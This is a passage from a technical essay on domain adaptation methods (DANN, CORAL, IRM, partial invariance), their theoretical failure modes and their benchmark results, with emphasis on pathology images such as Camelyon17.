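The second minus sign in step 4 makes the method adversarial. Suppose that, for one weight, the label gradient is 0.3 and the domain gradient is 0.5, with λ = 1 and μ = 0.1. The weight rises by 0.02. This increases the label loss slightly but increases the domain classifier's loss more, so L falls. Ganin and colleagues implemented the sign change with a "gradient reversal layer", which leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and reverses the gradient's sign in the backward pass, so standard software can train the whole network.

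In a small demonstration of DANN, the source data formed two interlocking half-moons, one per class, and the target data formed the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified part of the target data, while DANN classified all of it correctly.

### CORAL

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, replaced the domain classifier with a direct comparison of statistics. Their penalty is

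(1/4d²) ‖C_S − C_T‖²,

where d is the number of features, C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. If there are two features with the same variances in both domains, but their covariance is 1 in the source and 0 in the target, the penalty is 2/16 = 0.125.

Each training step computes both matrices from the current batches, adds λ times the penalty to the label loss, and updates the network. CORAL is simpler to optimize than DANN because it has no second classifier to train. Without the label loss, the network could make the penalty zero by mapping every image to the same point. Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

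Covariances do not reflect differences in feature means. If a new scanner adds 5 to every feature, C_T does not change, so the penalty does not change either. The version of CORAL in WILDS also penalizes differences between the mean features, so its penalty would increase. With several labeled source hospitals and no target data, the same penalty can be applied to pairs of source hospitals.

### IRM

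*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method, IRM, that looks for features on which one final classifier is optimal in all training environments. Suppose the environments are two countries, and 80 percent of cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, compared with 90 percent in the other's. Green grass predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, while a cow's shape is equally predictive in both. Pooling and shuffling the photographs hides this difference, so IRM keeps the two countries' data separate.

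Stated exactly, this requires solving one optimization problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an approximation, IRMv1. It minimizes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where f is the network's output and Rₑ is its average loss in domain e. The second term tests whether rescaling the output would help. If multiplying every score by 1.1 would lower the loss at one hospital, the classifier is not optimal there and the penalty is positive. A training step takes a labeled batch from each source domain, computes each domain's loss and this derivative, and updates the network on the total. It needs no target data.

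An example adapted from theirs shows what IRM gains and gives up. A disease's severity Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise, and a test result X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The variance of the cause and that of the noise in Y are both 10 at the first hospital and 20 at the second. The best linear rule for predicting severity then has these coefficients:

| Inputs | First hospital | Second hospital |
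|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1 | 1 |
| Test result only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Cause and test result | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the rule based on the cause is the same at both hospitals, so IRM should find that one. At these hospitals, it is much less accurate than the rule based on the test result, with an average squared error of 15 compared with about 1. But if the next hospital's instrument reads 10 units too high, the error of the rule based on the test result rises to about 95, while the error of the rule based on the cause doesn't change.

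Feature alignment would handle this example badly. The cause varies more at the second hospital than at the first, so a method that matches feature distributions would penalize the feature that transfers.

### The bound behind feature alignment

The theoretical case for DANN and CORAL rests on a bound that Ben-David and other colleagues had proved earlier. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it is

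ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + β.

A classifier's target error is at most the sum of its source error, a distance D between the domains, and the error β of the best joint classifier. D is the largest difference between how often two classifiers of the type under consideration disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Papers usually write it as ½ d_HΔH. β is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier can achieve.

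A team can reduce the first term by training on source labels, and D by aligning features, without target labels. DANN and CORAL do both but leave out β, which does require target labels.

Ignoring β is unsafe because it can change when a network aligns its features. All three terms then refer to classifiers that receive z instead of the original image, and these classifiers cannot recover a difference between two images that the feature extractor has discarded. Mapping every image to the same point makes D zero but leaves β large. The label loss prevents this collapse, but it protects only the information needed to classify source images, and classifying target images may require other information.

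### When class frequencies differ

Suppose half of the source patches are tumor but only a tenth of the target patches are, and training has matched the feature distributions exactly. The classifier receives only the features, so it must flag the same share, f, of patches in both domains.

- On the source, 50 percent of patches are tumor, so the error is at least |f − 0.5|.
- On the target, 10 percent are tumor, so the error is at least |f − 0.1|.
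- Whatever f is, the two errors sum to at least 0.4, or 40 percent.

A classifier that is perfect on the source flags half of the patches there, and because the features are aligned, it flags half of the target patches too. If 100 of 1,000 target patches are tumor, it flags 500, so at least 400 are false alarms. The alignment alone causes these errors, which can occur even when the original images are easy to classify in both domains.

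Imperfect alignment lowers the minimum total error but does not eliminate it. If the share of patches flagged can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the domains, the two error rates still sum to at least 30 percent. Small differences in frequency can also matter when the disease is rare. Pneumonia rates in the MIMIC and NIH chest X-rays differ by 5.5 points, so exact alignment would force the two error rates to sum to at least 5.5 percent, more than four times the share of NIH images that show pneumonia.

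Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general lower bound of this kind:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²,

where d_Y is the distance between the label frequencies of the two domains, d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions, and d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. (Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 to 1.) Better alignment lowers d_Z and so raises the minimum error. For the tumor example, d_Y is about 0.38 and the bound is only about 7 percent, much weaker than the 40 percent from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

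They also trained DANN on four pairs of handwritten and street-number digit datasets whose digit frequencies differ. Target accuracy peaked within ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, although overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve. Either way, a team without target labels would not know when to stop training.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that learn invariant features and minimize source error "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. That criticism is fair for exact alignment of unadjusted data. A team that knows the target frequency can first reweight the source to contain 10 percent tumor as well, and the counting argument no longer implies any error. If the team's estimate of the frequency is wrong, the problem returns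 in proportion to the mistake. Because Camelyon17's classes are balanced, results on it don't measure this failure.

### Matching the wrong classes

DANN and CORAL can fail even when class frequencies are the same in both domains, because they match the overall feature distributions without regard to class in the target domain. If half of each domain is tumor, a network can give target tumors the same features as normal source tissue, and vice versa. The distributions then match and source error is zero, but every target prediction is wrong. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on transfer from simulated to real environments, calls this cross-label matching.

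Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single measurement x:

- Source values lie evenly between −1 and 0. Those above −0.5 are positive.
- Target values lie evenly between 1 and 2. Those below 1.5 are positive.

The rule "positive if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every point in both domains correctly, so β is 0. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source value and subtracts 1 from every target value, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are perfectly aligned. But the upper half is now positive in the source and negative in the target. As with Targets A and B, any classifier's source and target errors then sum to 1, so alignment has raised β from 0 to 1.

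Before alignment, this example is pure covariate shift, which feature alignment is supposed to handle, because the same rule relates the original measurements to the labels in both domains. After alignment, the rule relating the features to the labels differs between the domains.

Training need not produce such a bad alignment, and starting from good pretrained features probably makes it less likely, because target tumors should already lie closer to source tumors than to normal tissue. But the loss itself does not favor the correct match. The risk is greatest under large shifts, when teams most need the method to work, because less of that initial closeness remains.

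### Too few training domains

IRM avoids both of these failures because it uses labels from every domain it compares. It can still keep a misleading feature if the source domains don't expose it. If cows stood on grass in 80 percent of the photographs from both countries, nothing in the data would distinguish grass from the shape of a cow. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) points out that a correlation learned in training may reverse at deployment rather than just disappear, which is worse than having no information.

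Features that do vary can also combine into one that appears stable. Suppose tumor patches have these average scores for hue and sharpness, normal patches have the same scores with a minus sign, and the noise is the same everywhere:

| | Hue | Sharpness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hospital 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Source hospital 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| New hospital | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Each score varies between the source hospitals, but their sum has the same relation to the label at both. IRM therefore does not rule out the sum, even though its relation to the label is reversed at the new hospital. A third source hospital with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 would reveal the problem, since the sum there is 0.8.

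Each training domain supplies one condition that the classifier must satisfy. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the guarantee for IRMv1 with a linear classifier requires more training domains than spurious features. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, so the guarantee would cover at most two spurious features, but there are at least four: stain, scanner, focus and image compression. The paper also shows a case in which IRMv1 had not found an invariant predictor even though the penalty was close to zero, so a low penalty at the end of training is weak evidence of success.

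### When invariance helps

Invariance can still be useful despite these failures. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) worked out when it helps a team that has plenty of labeled source data and a few labeled target cases. They analyzed linear regression on named features, such as columns in a patient record, and compared models that each use a different subset of those features.

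Their main example predicts a disease from two causes and two symptoms. In the target population, both causes and the first symptom shift by an amount t, while the second symptom keeps its relation to the disease. With noise of variance 1 throughout, models trained on unlimited source data have these squared errors on the target:

| Features used | No shift | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 3 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
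| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model with all four features is best until t reaches about 1.2. Beyond that, the model that omits the shifted symptom is better, by a margin that grows with the square of t. The model that uses only the causes is the most cautious, but its error is twice as large as necessary because it also discards a reliable symptom.

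The difficulty is knowing which features are stable. If the source data came from two populations that differed only in the first cause, IRM would return the same model as ordinary training, whose target error has no upper limit as t grows. A few target labels can settle the choice instead. Kostin and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

1. Train a source model for each plausible set of features, and a separate model on half of the labeled target cases.
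2. Discard every source model whose predictions on the target are too far from those of the target model. If none remain, use the target model.
3. On the other half of the target cases, combine the remaining models, discard any that are far from the combination, and repeat until nothing changes or none remain. Use the final combination, or the closest of the last remaining models.

The second step protects against doing much worse than training on the target labels alone. Once there are enough target labels for the regression to be stable, the number needed to choose between two models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their target errors. Going from t = 6 to t = 1.5 reduces Δ from 3.83 to 0.08, so the choice requires about 46 times as many labels. Kostin and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, which shows that with far fewer labels, no algorithm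 can reliably avoid an extra error of order Δ.

Simulations with only four or eight target labels showed the same pattern. The procedure chose good models when the shift was small or large. At intermediate shifts, four labels were too few to rule out the bad models, and the procedure did worse than using the stable features alone. With eight labels, the gap was much smaller.

Invariance is therefore most valuable when the shift is large, the stable features predict well on their own, and target labels are scarce. With many target labels, a model trained directly on them will perform as well. The theory does not cover deep networks that learn their own features, where there is no list of columns to choose from. It also does not specify how to find the candidate feature sets. In a test on gene-expression data, standard invariance tests accepted no set of genes, so Kostin and colleagues had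 to consider all 512 possible sets.

### Partial invariance

Sometimes the relation between the inputs and the label changes, so no useful set of features has a stable relation to the label. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) showed that a team can still make progress if some consequence of the label behaves consistently.

Suppose a blood marker averages 8 in 60-year-olds who have a disease and 3 in those who don't, at every hospital. At the source hospitals, half of 60-year-olds have the disease, so the marker averages 5.5 in that age group. At a new hospital it averages 4. If p is the share with the disease there, then

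8p + 3(1 − p) = 4,

which gives p = 20 percent. The team has learned how the disease rate at that age changed without a single label from the new hospital. It repeats the calculation at other ages and predicts the more likely class for each patient.

The general form is P(y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψ(x)). The function ρ_y is the same in every domain, so the team can learn it from labeled source data. The function ψ changes between domains but doesn't involve the label, so the team can estimate it from unlabeled target data. In the example, ψ is the marker's average at each age, and ρ_y contains the numbers 8 and 3.

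The method can estimate p without target labels because it assumes that the marker has the same average within each class everywhere. Without an added assumption like this, only target labels can reveal concept shift. The method handles a change in who gets the disease, but not a change in what the hospital counts as the disease. If the new hospital started to include milder cases, the average among patients with the disease would fall below 8 and the estimate of p would be wrong.

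It also needs enough markers. With L classes, the exact version requires L − 1 of them, and their averages must differ between classes in a way that allows a unique solution. When a team doesn't know which features qualify, Goddard and Xiang's algorithm searches combinations of features and penalizes those whose behavior differs between source domains. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

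In their simulations with two classes, the method reached about 95 percent accuracy in the new domain, compared with about 45 percent for an ordinary neural network. However, they designed the data to satisfy the method's assumptions and made the change between domains very large. A better test used a light tunnel, a tabletop optical device with known physics, where the task was to classify a lamp's brightness into one of three levels. The neural-network version of the method beat the alternatives whichever of the three domains they held out. But the device has well-understood variables and reliable sensors, which patient records usually lack.

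### Assumptions a team can test

Most of these checks need a small labeled target sample, such as the 200 cases recommended earlier for measuring accuracy.

1. **Class frequencies match.** Compare the share of each class in the source with its share in a random target sample. For two classes, the difference is the least that exact alignment would add to the combined error. If it is large, reweight the source before aligning, or don't align.

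2. **The features differ between domains.** Train a classifier to tell source features from target features, and measure its error e on held-out cases. Ganin and colleagues use 2(1 − 2e) as a distance, which is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 2 when it is always right. If the distance is already near 0, alignment has little left to do.

3. **One classifier can serve both domains.** Train a classifier on labeled features from both, giving each domain equal weight, and add up its errors on held-out source and target cases. Do this before and after alignment. If the sum rises, the alignment has probably removed information that the target needs.

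4. **The right classes match.** For each class, check which source class the labeled target cases now lie closest to. Confidence cannot replace this check, because a network that has swapped two classes can be confident about both.

5. **The source domains expose the misleading features.** Before using IRM, list the factors that should not affect the answer and check that each one's relation to the label varies between source domains. There should be more domains than factors. Then leave out one domain at a time and test on it.

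6. **The stable features are sufficient.** Compare a model restricted to them with one that uses everything, on both source and target cases. If the restricted model loses 10 points on the source, it is worth using only where the shift would cost the full model more than that.

7. **A marker behaves consistently.** Before relying on partial invariance, compare the marker's average within each class, among otherwise similar patients, across the source hospitals. Then check it on labeled target cases, since agreement among the source hospitals does not guarantee that the new one will agree with them.

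## How feature alignment has performed on realistic benchmarks

Feature alignment became known for its results on visually obvious shifts. Researchers trained a classifier on photographs and tested it on sketches of the same objects, or trained it on handwritten digits and tested it on street numbers. Alignment and other adaptation methods often beat ordinary training on these tests. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed this with their own code on DomainNet, which contains 345 kinds of object in six styles. When they trained on photographs and tested on sketches, every method they tried except CORAL did better than ordinary training.

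Many of the published gains were hard to interpret, because papers differed in more than the method they proposed. Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, took the published code for five adaptation methods, switched off the adaptation and trained on source data alone. All five programs should then have reached the same target accuracy, but they didn't. Some code used a deeper classifier, for example, or combined predictions from ten crops of each test image. A new method could beat an old one because of a detail unrelated to alignment.

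### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz removed most of these differences in 2020 with DomainBed, a shared test for domain generalization. Domain generalization provides no target data, so CORAL and DANN align the source domains with one another. The first version of the study compared nine methods and the conference version compared 14, both on seven image datasets. Except on two simple digit datasets, every method started from the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and used the same augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. The conference version required training 58,000 models.

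They chose among the 20 settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out data from the source domains, on a source domain left out of training, and on labeled target data. A team deploying to an unseen domain can't use the third. The table gives average target accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Method | Chosen on source data | Chosen on a left-out source domain | Chosen on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
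| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, and that none of the improvements was statistically significant. But in their own results, CORAL was 1.8 points ahead of ordinary training when they chose settings on a left-out domain. With settings chosen on source data, CORAL also beat ordinary training on all five datasets of real images, by between 0.6 and 2.2 points. They recommended either ordinary training or CORAL, which seems fair.

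Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of ordinary training by almost 4 points, about four times CORAL's advantage. Some earlier papers had used the smaller network, which helps explain why carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best published results.

A near tie with ordinary training is also weak evidence that a penalty is harmless. Most of the methods behave like ordinary training at some settings, such as a penalty weight close to zero, so tuning may have effectively switched the penalty off.

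### WILDS 2.0

DomainBed does not provide target data for training, which DANN and CORAL were designed to use, and many of its shifts are changes of artistic style. WILDS 2.0, the 2021 extension of WILDS by Sagawa and colleagues, addressed both limitations. It added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, which cover tissue slides, wildlife cameras, satellite images, wheat fields, molecules and text.

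Besides CORAL and DANN, they tested self-training methods (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student) and SwAV, which also use unlabeled data. SwAV pretrains the network on unlabeled images by sorting them into clusters and training the network to put different altered versions of the same image in the same cluster. They then fine-tuned the network on labeled source images.

Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method carefully on each dataset. They ran a random search, then chose the settings and stopping point using a labeled validation domain separate from both source and target. For Camelyon17, this domain was the fourth hospital. They didn't use target labels for tuning, but a team with labels from only one hospital couldn't tune this well. On image classification tasks, they used the same augmentation for all methods. The study took more than 600 experiments, with three to ten runs for each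 result.

The table covers the three image classification tasks. It gives accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, accuracy in the worst region for satellite images, and macro F1 for wildlife cameras. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over classes, so rare species count as much as common ones. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Training | Camelyon17 | Satellite images | Wildlife cameras |
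|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no augmentation | 70.8 ± 7.2 | 33.7 ± 1.5 | 30.6 ± 1.1 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 82.0 ± 7.4 | 34.8 ± 1.5 | 32.2 ± 1.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 ± 6.6 | 34.1 ± 0.6 | 27.9 ± 0.4 |
| DANN | 68.4 ± 9.2 | 34.6 ± 1.7 | 31.9 ± 1.4 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 ± 8.2 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 30.3 ± 0.4 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 ± 4.9 | 32.1 ± 2.0 | 31.0 ± 1.3 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 37.8 ± 0.6 | 32.1 ± 0.7 |
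| SwAV | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 36.3 ± 1.0 | 29.0 ± 2.0 |
| Ordinary, with labels for the added images | not run | 58.7 ± 1.4 | 44.0 ± 2.3 |

On Camelyon17, augmentation alone, including random color changes that imitate differences in staining, added 11 points of accuracy. Adding DANN to the same augmentation removed the whole gain and also lowered accuracy at the source hospitals from 90.6 to 86.9 percent.

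Scores from ordinary training have a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs, so two runs that differ only in their random seed could easily score 75 and 89 percent. A study with one run per method might have ranked the methods in almost any order. Even with ten runs of each, CORAL's 4-point deficit could be chance, but DANN's deficit of almost 14 points is too large to be.

SwAV used unlabeled slides from the same hospital as those used by DANN and reached 91.4 percent, and its results varied much less between runs. The slides therefore contained useful information that alignment did not use. Noisy Student also did well, while FixMatch, a similar method, did badly. FixMatch updates its pseudo-labels with every batch from the start of training, but Noisy Student first trains a complete model on the labeled data and updates its pseudo-labels only occasionally. Sagawa and colleagues suggest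 that frequent updates may hurt generalization.

On the satellite images, the best method for using unlabeled data gained 3 points, while using labels for the same images gained 24. Labeling the roughly 173,000 target images is expensive, but the difference shows how much of the shift the unlabeled methods left unsolved. In the wildlife task, the unlabeled pictures came only from additional cameras, not the target ones, and no method beat ordinary training.

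CORAL and DANN scored below ordinary training on all six datasets where Sagawa and colleagues tested them. Some gaps were negligible, such as DANN's on one set of satellite images. Others were large, including those on a task that uses satellite images to predict an area's wealth. There, the correlation with true wealth fell from 0.49 with ordinary training to 0.36 with CORAL and 0.33 with DANN. SwAV also scored below ordinary training on this task, at 0.45, so its success on tissue slides does not mean it is safe to use by default.

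A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain why DANN hurt performance on tissue slides, because the same code improved performance on the photo-to-sketch test. That improvement would have been a poor reason to use DANN in a hospital.

### Whether stronger backbones changed the result

Many of the models in WILDS 2.0 started from ImageNet weights. A stronger pretrained network could provide better features to align, or it could leave less for alignment to improve.

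The results of Kalluri and colleagues mostly support the second possibility. In transfer from photographs to clip art, the best adaptation method improved accuracy over source-only training by a relative 20 percent (about 9 points) with a ResNet-50, but by only 7 percent (about 4 points) with Swin, a newer network of similar size. Swin without any adaptation reached 55.5 percent on the clip art, slightly more than the best adapted ResNet-50. Switching to the newer network therefore helped about as much as adaptation did, and it required no target data.

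They also compared four adaptation methods on three kinds of shift, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on a million ImageNet images:

| Training | Photographs to clip art | Bird photographs to drawings | Places in the US to places in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 41.5% | 50.2% | 34.6% |
| ToAlign | 49.3% | 62.8% | 30.4% |
| MemSAC | 50.8% | 62.9% | 33.0% |
| MDD | 42.4% | 59.8% | 30.8% |
| DALN | 47.6% | 61.5% | 26.9% |

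Every method helped when the image style changed but hurt when the country changed. One possible cause of the losses is that some kinds of place are more common in one region than in the other, which would make exact alignment harmful. Kalluri and colleagues used each method's default settings, so better tuning might have reduced the losses.

Pretraining on suitable images was more reliable. A network pretrained on photographs of places reached 42.0 percent accuracy on the Asian images without adaptation, and all four adaptation methods lowered its accuracy. Adaptation still helped on the bird drawings, where pretraining on nature photographs raised accuracy from 50.2 to 58.8 percent and ToAlign then raised it to 67.5 percent.

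More unlabeled data barely improved accuracy for any of these methods. In most cases, using a quarter of the unlabeled target images gave accuracy within 1 point of using all of them, whereas doubling the labeled source data raised accuracy by up to 10 percent. Kalluri and colleagues suggest that, in methods like DANN, this may be because the domain classifier's accuracy stopped improving at about the same amount of data, so more images did not improve the training signal it gave the feature extractor.

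On DomainBed's five datasets of real images, CORAL beat ordinary training by 1.3 points with a ResNet-50 backbone, but it had no advantage with a CLIP backbone. When Teterwak and colleagues tested it with CLIP on the same datasets, CORAL scored 65.0 percent, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning (65.5) and well below CLIP with no fine-tuning (71.5). The two studies tuned their methods differently, and neither used target data.

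**Several shifts at once.** Jeon, Choi and colleagues trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of source and target in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025). In most pairs, they combined shifts deliberately, for instance by making an object's color predict its label in the source data while leaving some backgrounds out. They also used Camelyon17, the satellite images and the wildlife camera images. The table gives average accuracy on these three datasets for models pretrained on ImageNet.

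| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 61.6% |
| With IRM | 57.9% |
| With CausIRL (two versions) | 65.9% and 68.1% |
| With augmentation (four kinds) | 66.5% to 70.3% |
| ViT (a larger network), ordinary training | 70.9% |

CausIRL matches feature distributions across the source data, so its gain of up to 6.5 points is evidence that alignment can help on realistic shifts. But standard augmentation did as well or better and is much simpler to use. Jeon and colleagues excluded methods that use target data, so their results don't show how well DANN works in its usual role.

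They also tested general models without training them on the task, and these did poorly on specialized images. On Camelyon17, CLIP scored 50.0 percent, no better than chance, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 58 percent. Current general models are much stronger, but a team should test them on its own slides before relying on them.

**Frozen language models.** Tran, Lahni and colleagues tested alignment on pretrained language models with fixed weights in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (July 2026). They trained a small network on the models' features to classify product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and used unlabeled text from the target domains, movie reviews and financial news, for alignment. Besides DANN, they used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which penalizes a distance between the source and target feature distributions and needs no domain classifier.

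On movie reviews, which resemble the source, no combination of methods raised macro F1 by more than 0.003, and some lowered it by 0.02 or more. The results on financial news depended on the language model:

| Frozen model | No alignment | DANN | MMD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.665 |
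| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.331 | 0.412 |
| FinBERT, pretrained on financial text | 0.902 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.891 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the pretrained model does not cover the target and can hurt when it does. They suggest that DANN made FinBERT worse by suppressing features specific to financial language.

This rule is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The financial test set has only 93 sentences, most results come from a single run, and the unlabeled text used for alignment included the test sentences. The smallest model started at 0.309, close to the 0.28 a classifier would score by labeling every sentence negative, so its large gain may come partly from correcting a badly placed threshold. The largest model scored 0.421 in this experiment but 0.944 when Tran and colleagues adapted it to movie reviews first, a bigger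 change than any choice of alignment method produced.

### Whether the benchmarks are fair to alignment

DANN and CORAL are about ten years old, but newer alignment methods do not clearly avoid the same problem. When Kalluri and colleagues tested several methods with the same backbone, the most advanced one, PMTrans, did worse than an older method on both bird drawings and clip art. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports large gains over ordinary training, including 38.9 percent on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. But its method trains for a range of plausible target distributions instead of bringing the source and target features closer together. According to the paper, classical alignment often matches misleading attributes such as the background.

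A better defense of alignment is that it was poorly tuned. Sagawa and colleagues found that settings strongly affect target accuracy, and they expect better tuning methods to help. But in DomainBed, even with settings chosen using target labels, DANN scored a point below ordinary training and CORAL only half a point above it. Trying more than 20 settings brought no significant improvement. Even if alignment works with the right tuning, it is of little use to a team that can't do that tuning, and real teams have to tune under worse conditions than these, as SKADA-Bench showed. Having some labeled validation data doesn't always solve the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that when minority groups were small, validation scores sometimes favored settings that did worse on the test data.

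A more serious criticism is that many benchmarks reward shortcuts, so an invariant model cannot score highest. Suppose the shape of nuclei gives the right answer for 75 percent of patches at every hospital, while the shade of the stain gives it for 90 percent at the source hospitals and 80 percent at the test hospital. A model that relies on stain scores 80 percent on the test, and one that ignores it scores 75. If stain is right only 30 percent of the time at the next hospital, the model that ignores it does better there, but the benchmark does not test for this.

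Colored MNIST does include such a reversal. Its images are handwritten digits whose color predicts the label in two domains and predicts the opposite in a third. Galstyan (2022) notes in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that most invariance methods beat ordinary training on toy problems like this. In DomainBed, the advantage depended on which data Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to choose the settings. IRM scored 67.7 percent and ordinary training 57.8 percent when they used target labels, but the scores were 52.0 and 51.5 percent when they used source data. Using color raises accuracy on the source domains, so choosing settings by source accuracy favors models that still rely on color.

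This criticism applies to some benchmarks more than others. Models that do better on the source data in the WILDS satellite images also do better on the target data, so alignment's failure to improve accuracy there is weak evidence against invariance. DANN's poor result on Camelyon17 is stronger evidence, because source accuracy is a poor predictor of target accuracy on that benchmark, and a model could easily lose some source accuracy and still do better at the new hospital.

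The choice of training domains can matter more than the choice of method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added one more domain to Colored MNIST. When the new domain reversed the usual link between color and label, as the hardest domain does, accuracy on the worst domain moved much closer to the median for the methods tested. When the new domain weakened the link without reversing it, the large gap between worst and median accuracy remained. A team that suspects a shortcut therefore has reason to look for a domain, such as another hospital, where the shortcut fails and include it in training.

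Other critics doubt that the tests are realistic and independent. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the later benchmark NICO++ showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that DomainBed's use of pretrained weights and a single test domain risks leaking information about the test data. If ImageNet already contains pictures like those in the test domain, ordinary training will look more robust than it is. This matters a great deal for judging algorithms, but less for a team choosing one, because the team will also start from a pretrained model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about their own datasets, because the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to label a few cartoons.

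**Averages that hide failures.** Invariance may protect a minority of cases at the expense of the rest, and an average then makes it look worse than it is. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives a clear example with text classifiers trained on data in which a cue about actors went along with the label:

| Test cases | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
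| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Ordinary training averages 3 points higher across the three groups, but IRM is almost 10 points better where the cue misleads. Among cases that contain the cue, IRM makes fewer errors only if the cue is wrong at least about 60 percent of the time. IRM is therefore rarely the better choice for a team that cares mainly about total errors, though it might suit one that must protect the worst-served group of patients.

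This defense is stronger for IRM than for feature alignment. Several WILDS tasks already score models on their weakest groups, and feature alignment did not help on those tasks either. On Amazon reviews, where the measure is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, CORAL and DANN both scored 53.3 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for ordinary training.

Rebalancing the training data can also improve accuracy on minority groups. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed disturbance to the inputs of a fully trained model and noted which predictions flipped. Predictions flip much more often for examples that contradict a shortcut, because the model has fitted them one by one instead of by a common rule. Giving these examples more influence when retraining raised accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 percent. With true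 group labels, accuracy reached 85.8 percent. A team that has recorded the scanner or background for each case should therefore use those records to rebalance its data before trying to align features.

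## Training invariance to a known nuisance

Feature alignment compares whole collections of images, so it cannot distinguish differences between two hospitals' scanners from differences between their patients. A laboratory can separate the two by scanning the same slide on two scanners. Both images show the same cells and should get the same diagnosis, so any difference between a model's outputs for them comes from the scanners. The scanner is a known nuisance factor because the team can identify it, knows it should not affect the diagnosis, and can change it while keeping the tissue the same.

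DANN and CORAL can fail in two ways that training on matched pairs avoids. Making the two feature distributions equal forces errors when tumors are more common in one domain than in the other. The network can also meet the objective by matching tumors from one scanner with normal tissue from another. Training on matched pairs avoids both failures because it matches each scan with another scan of the same patch, which has the same label however common tumors are.

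### Measuring how strongly a model encodes the hospital

A pathology foundation model turns each patch into a list of features, on which a hospital can train a small classifier for its own task. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centers. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features and computed a robustness index:

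index = (neighbors with the same cancer type) / (neighbors from the same center).

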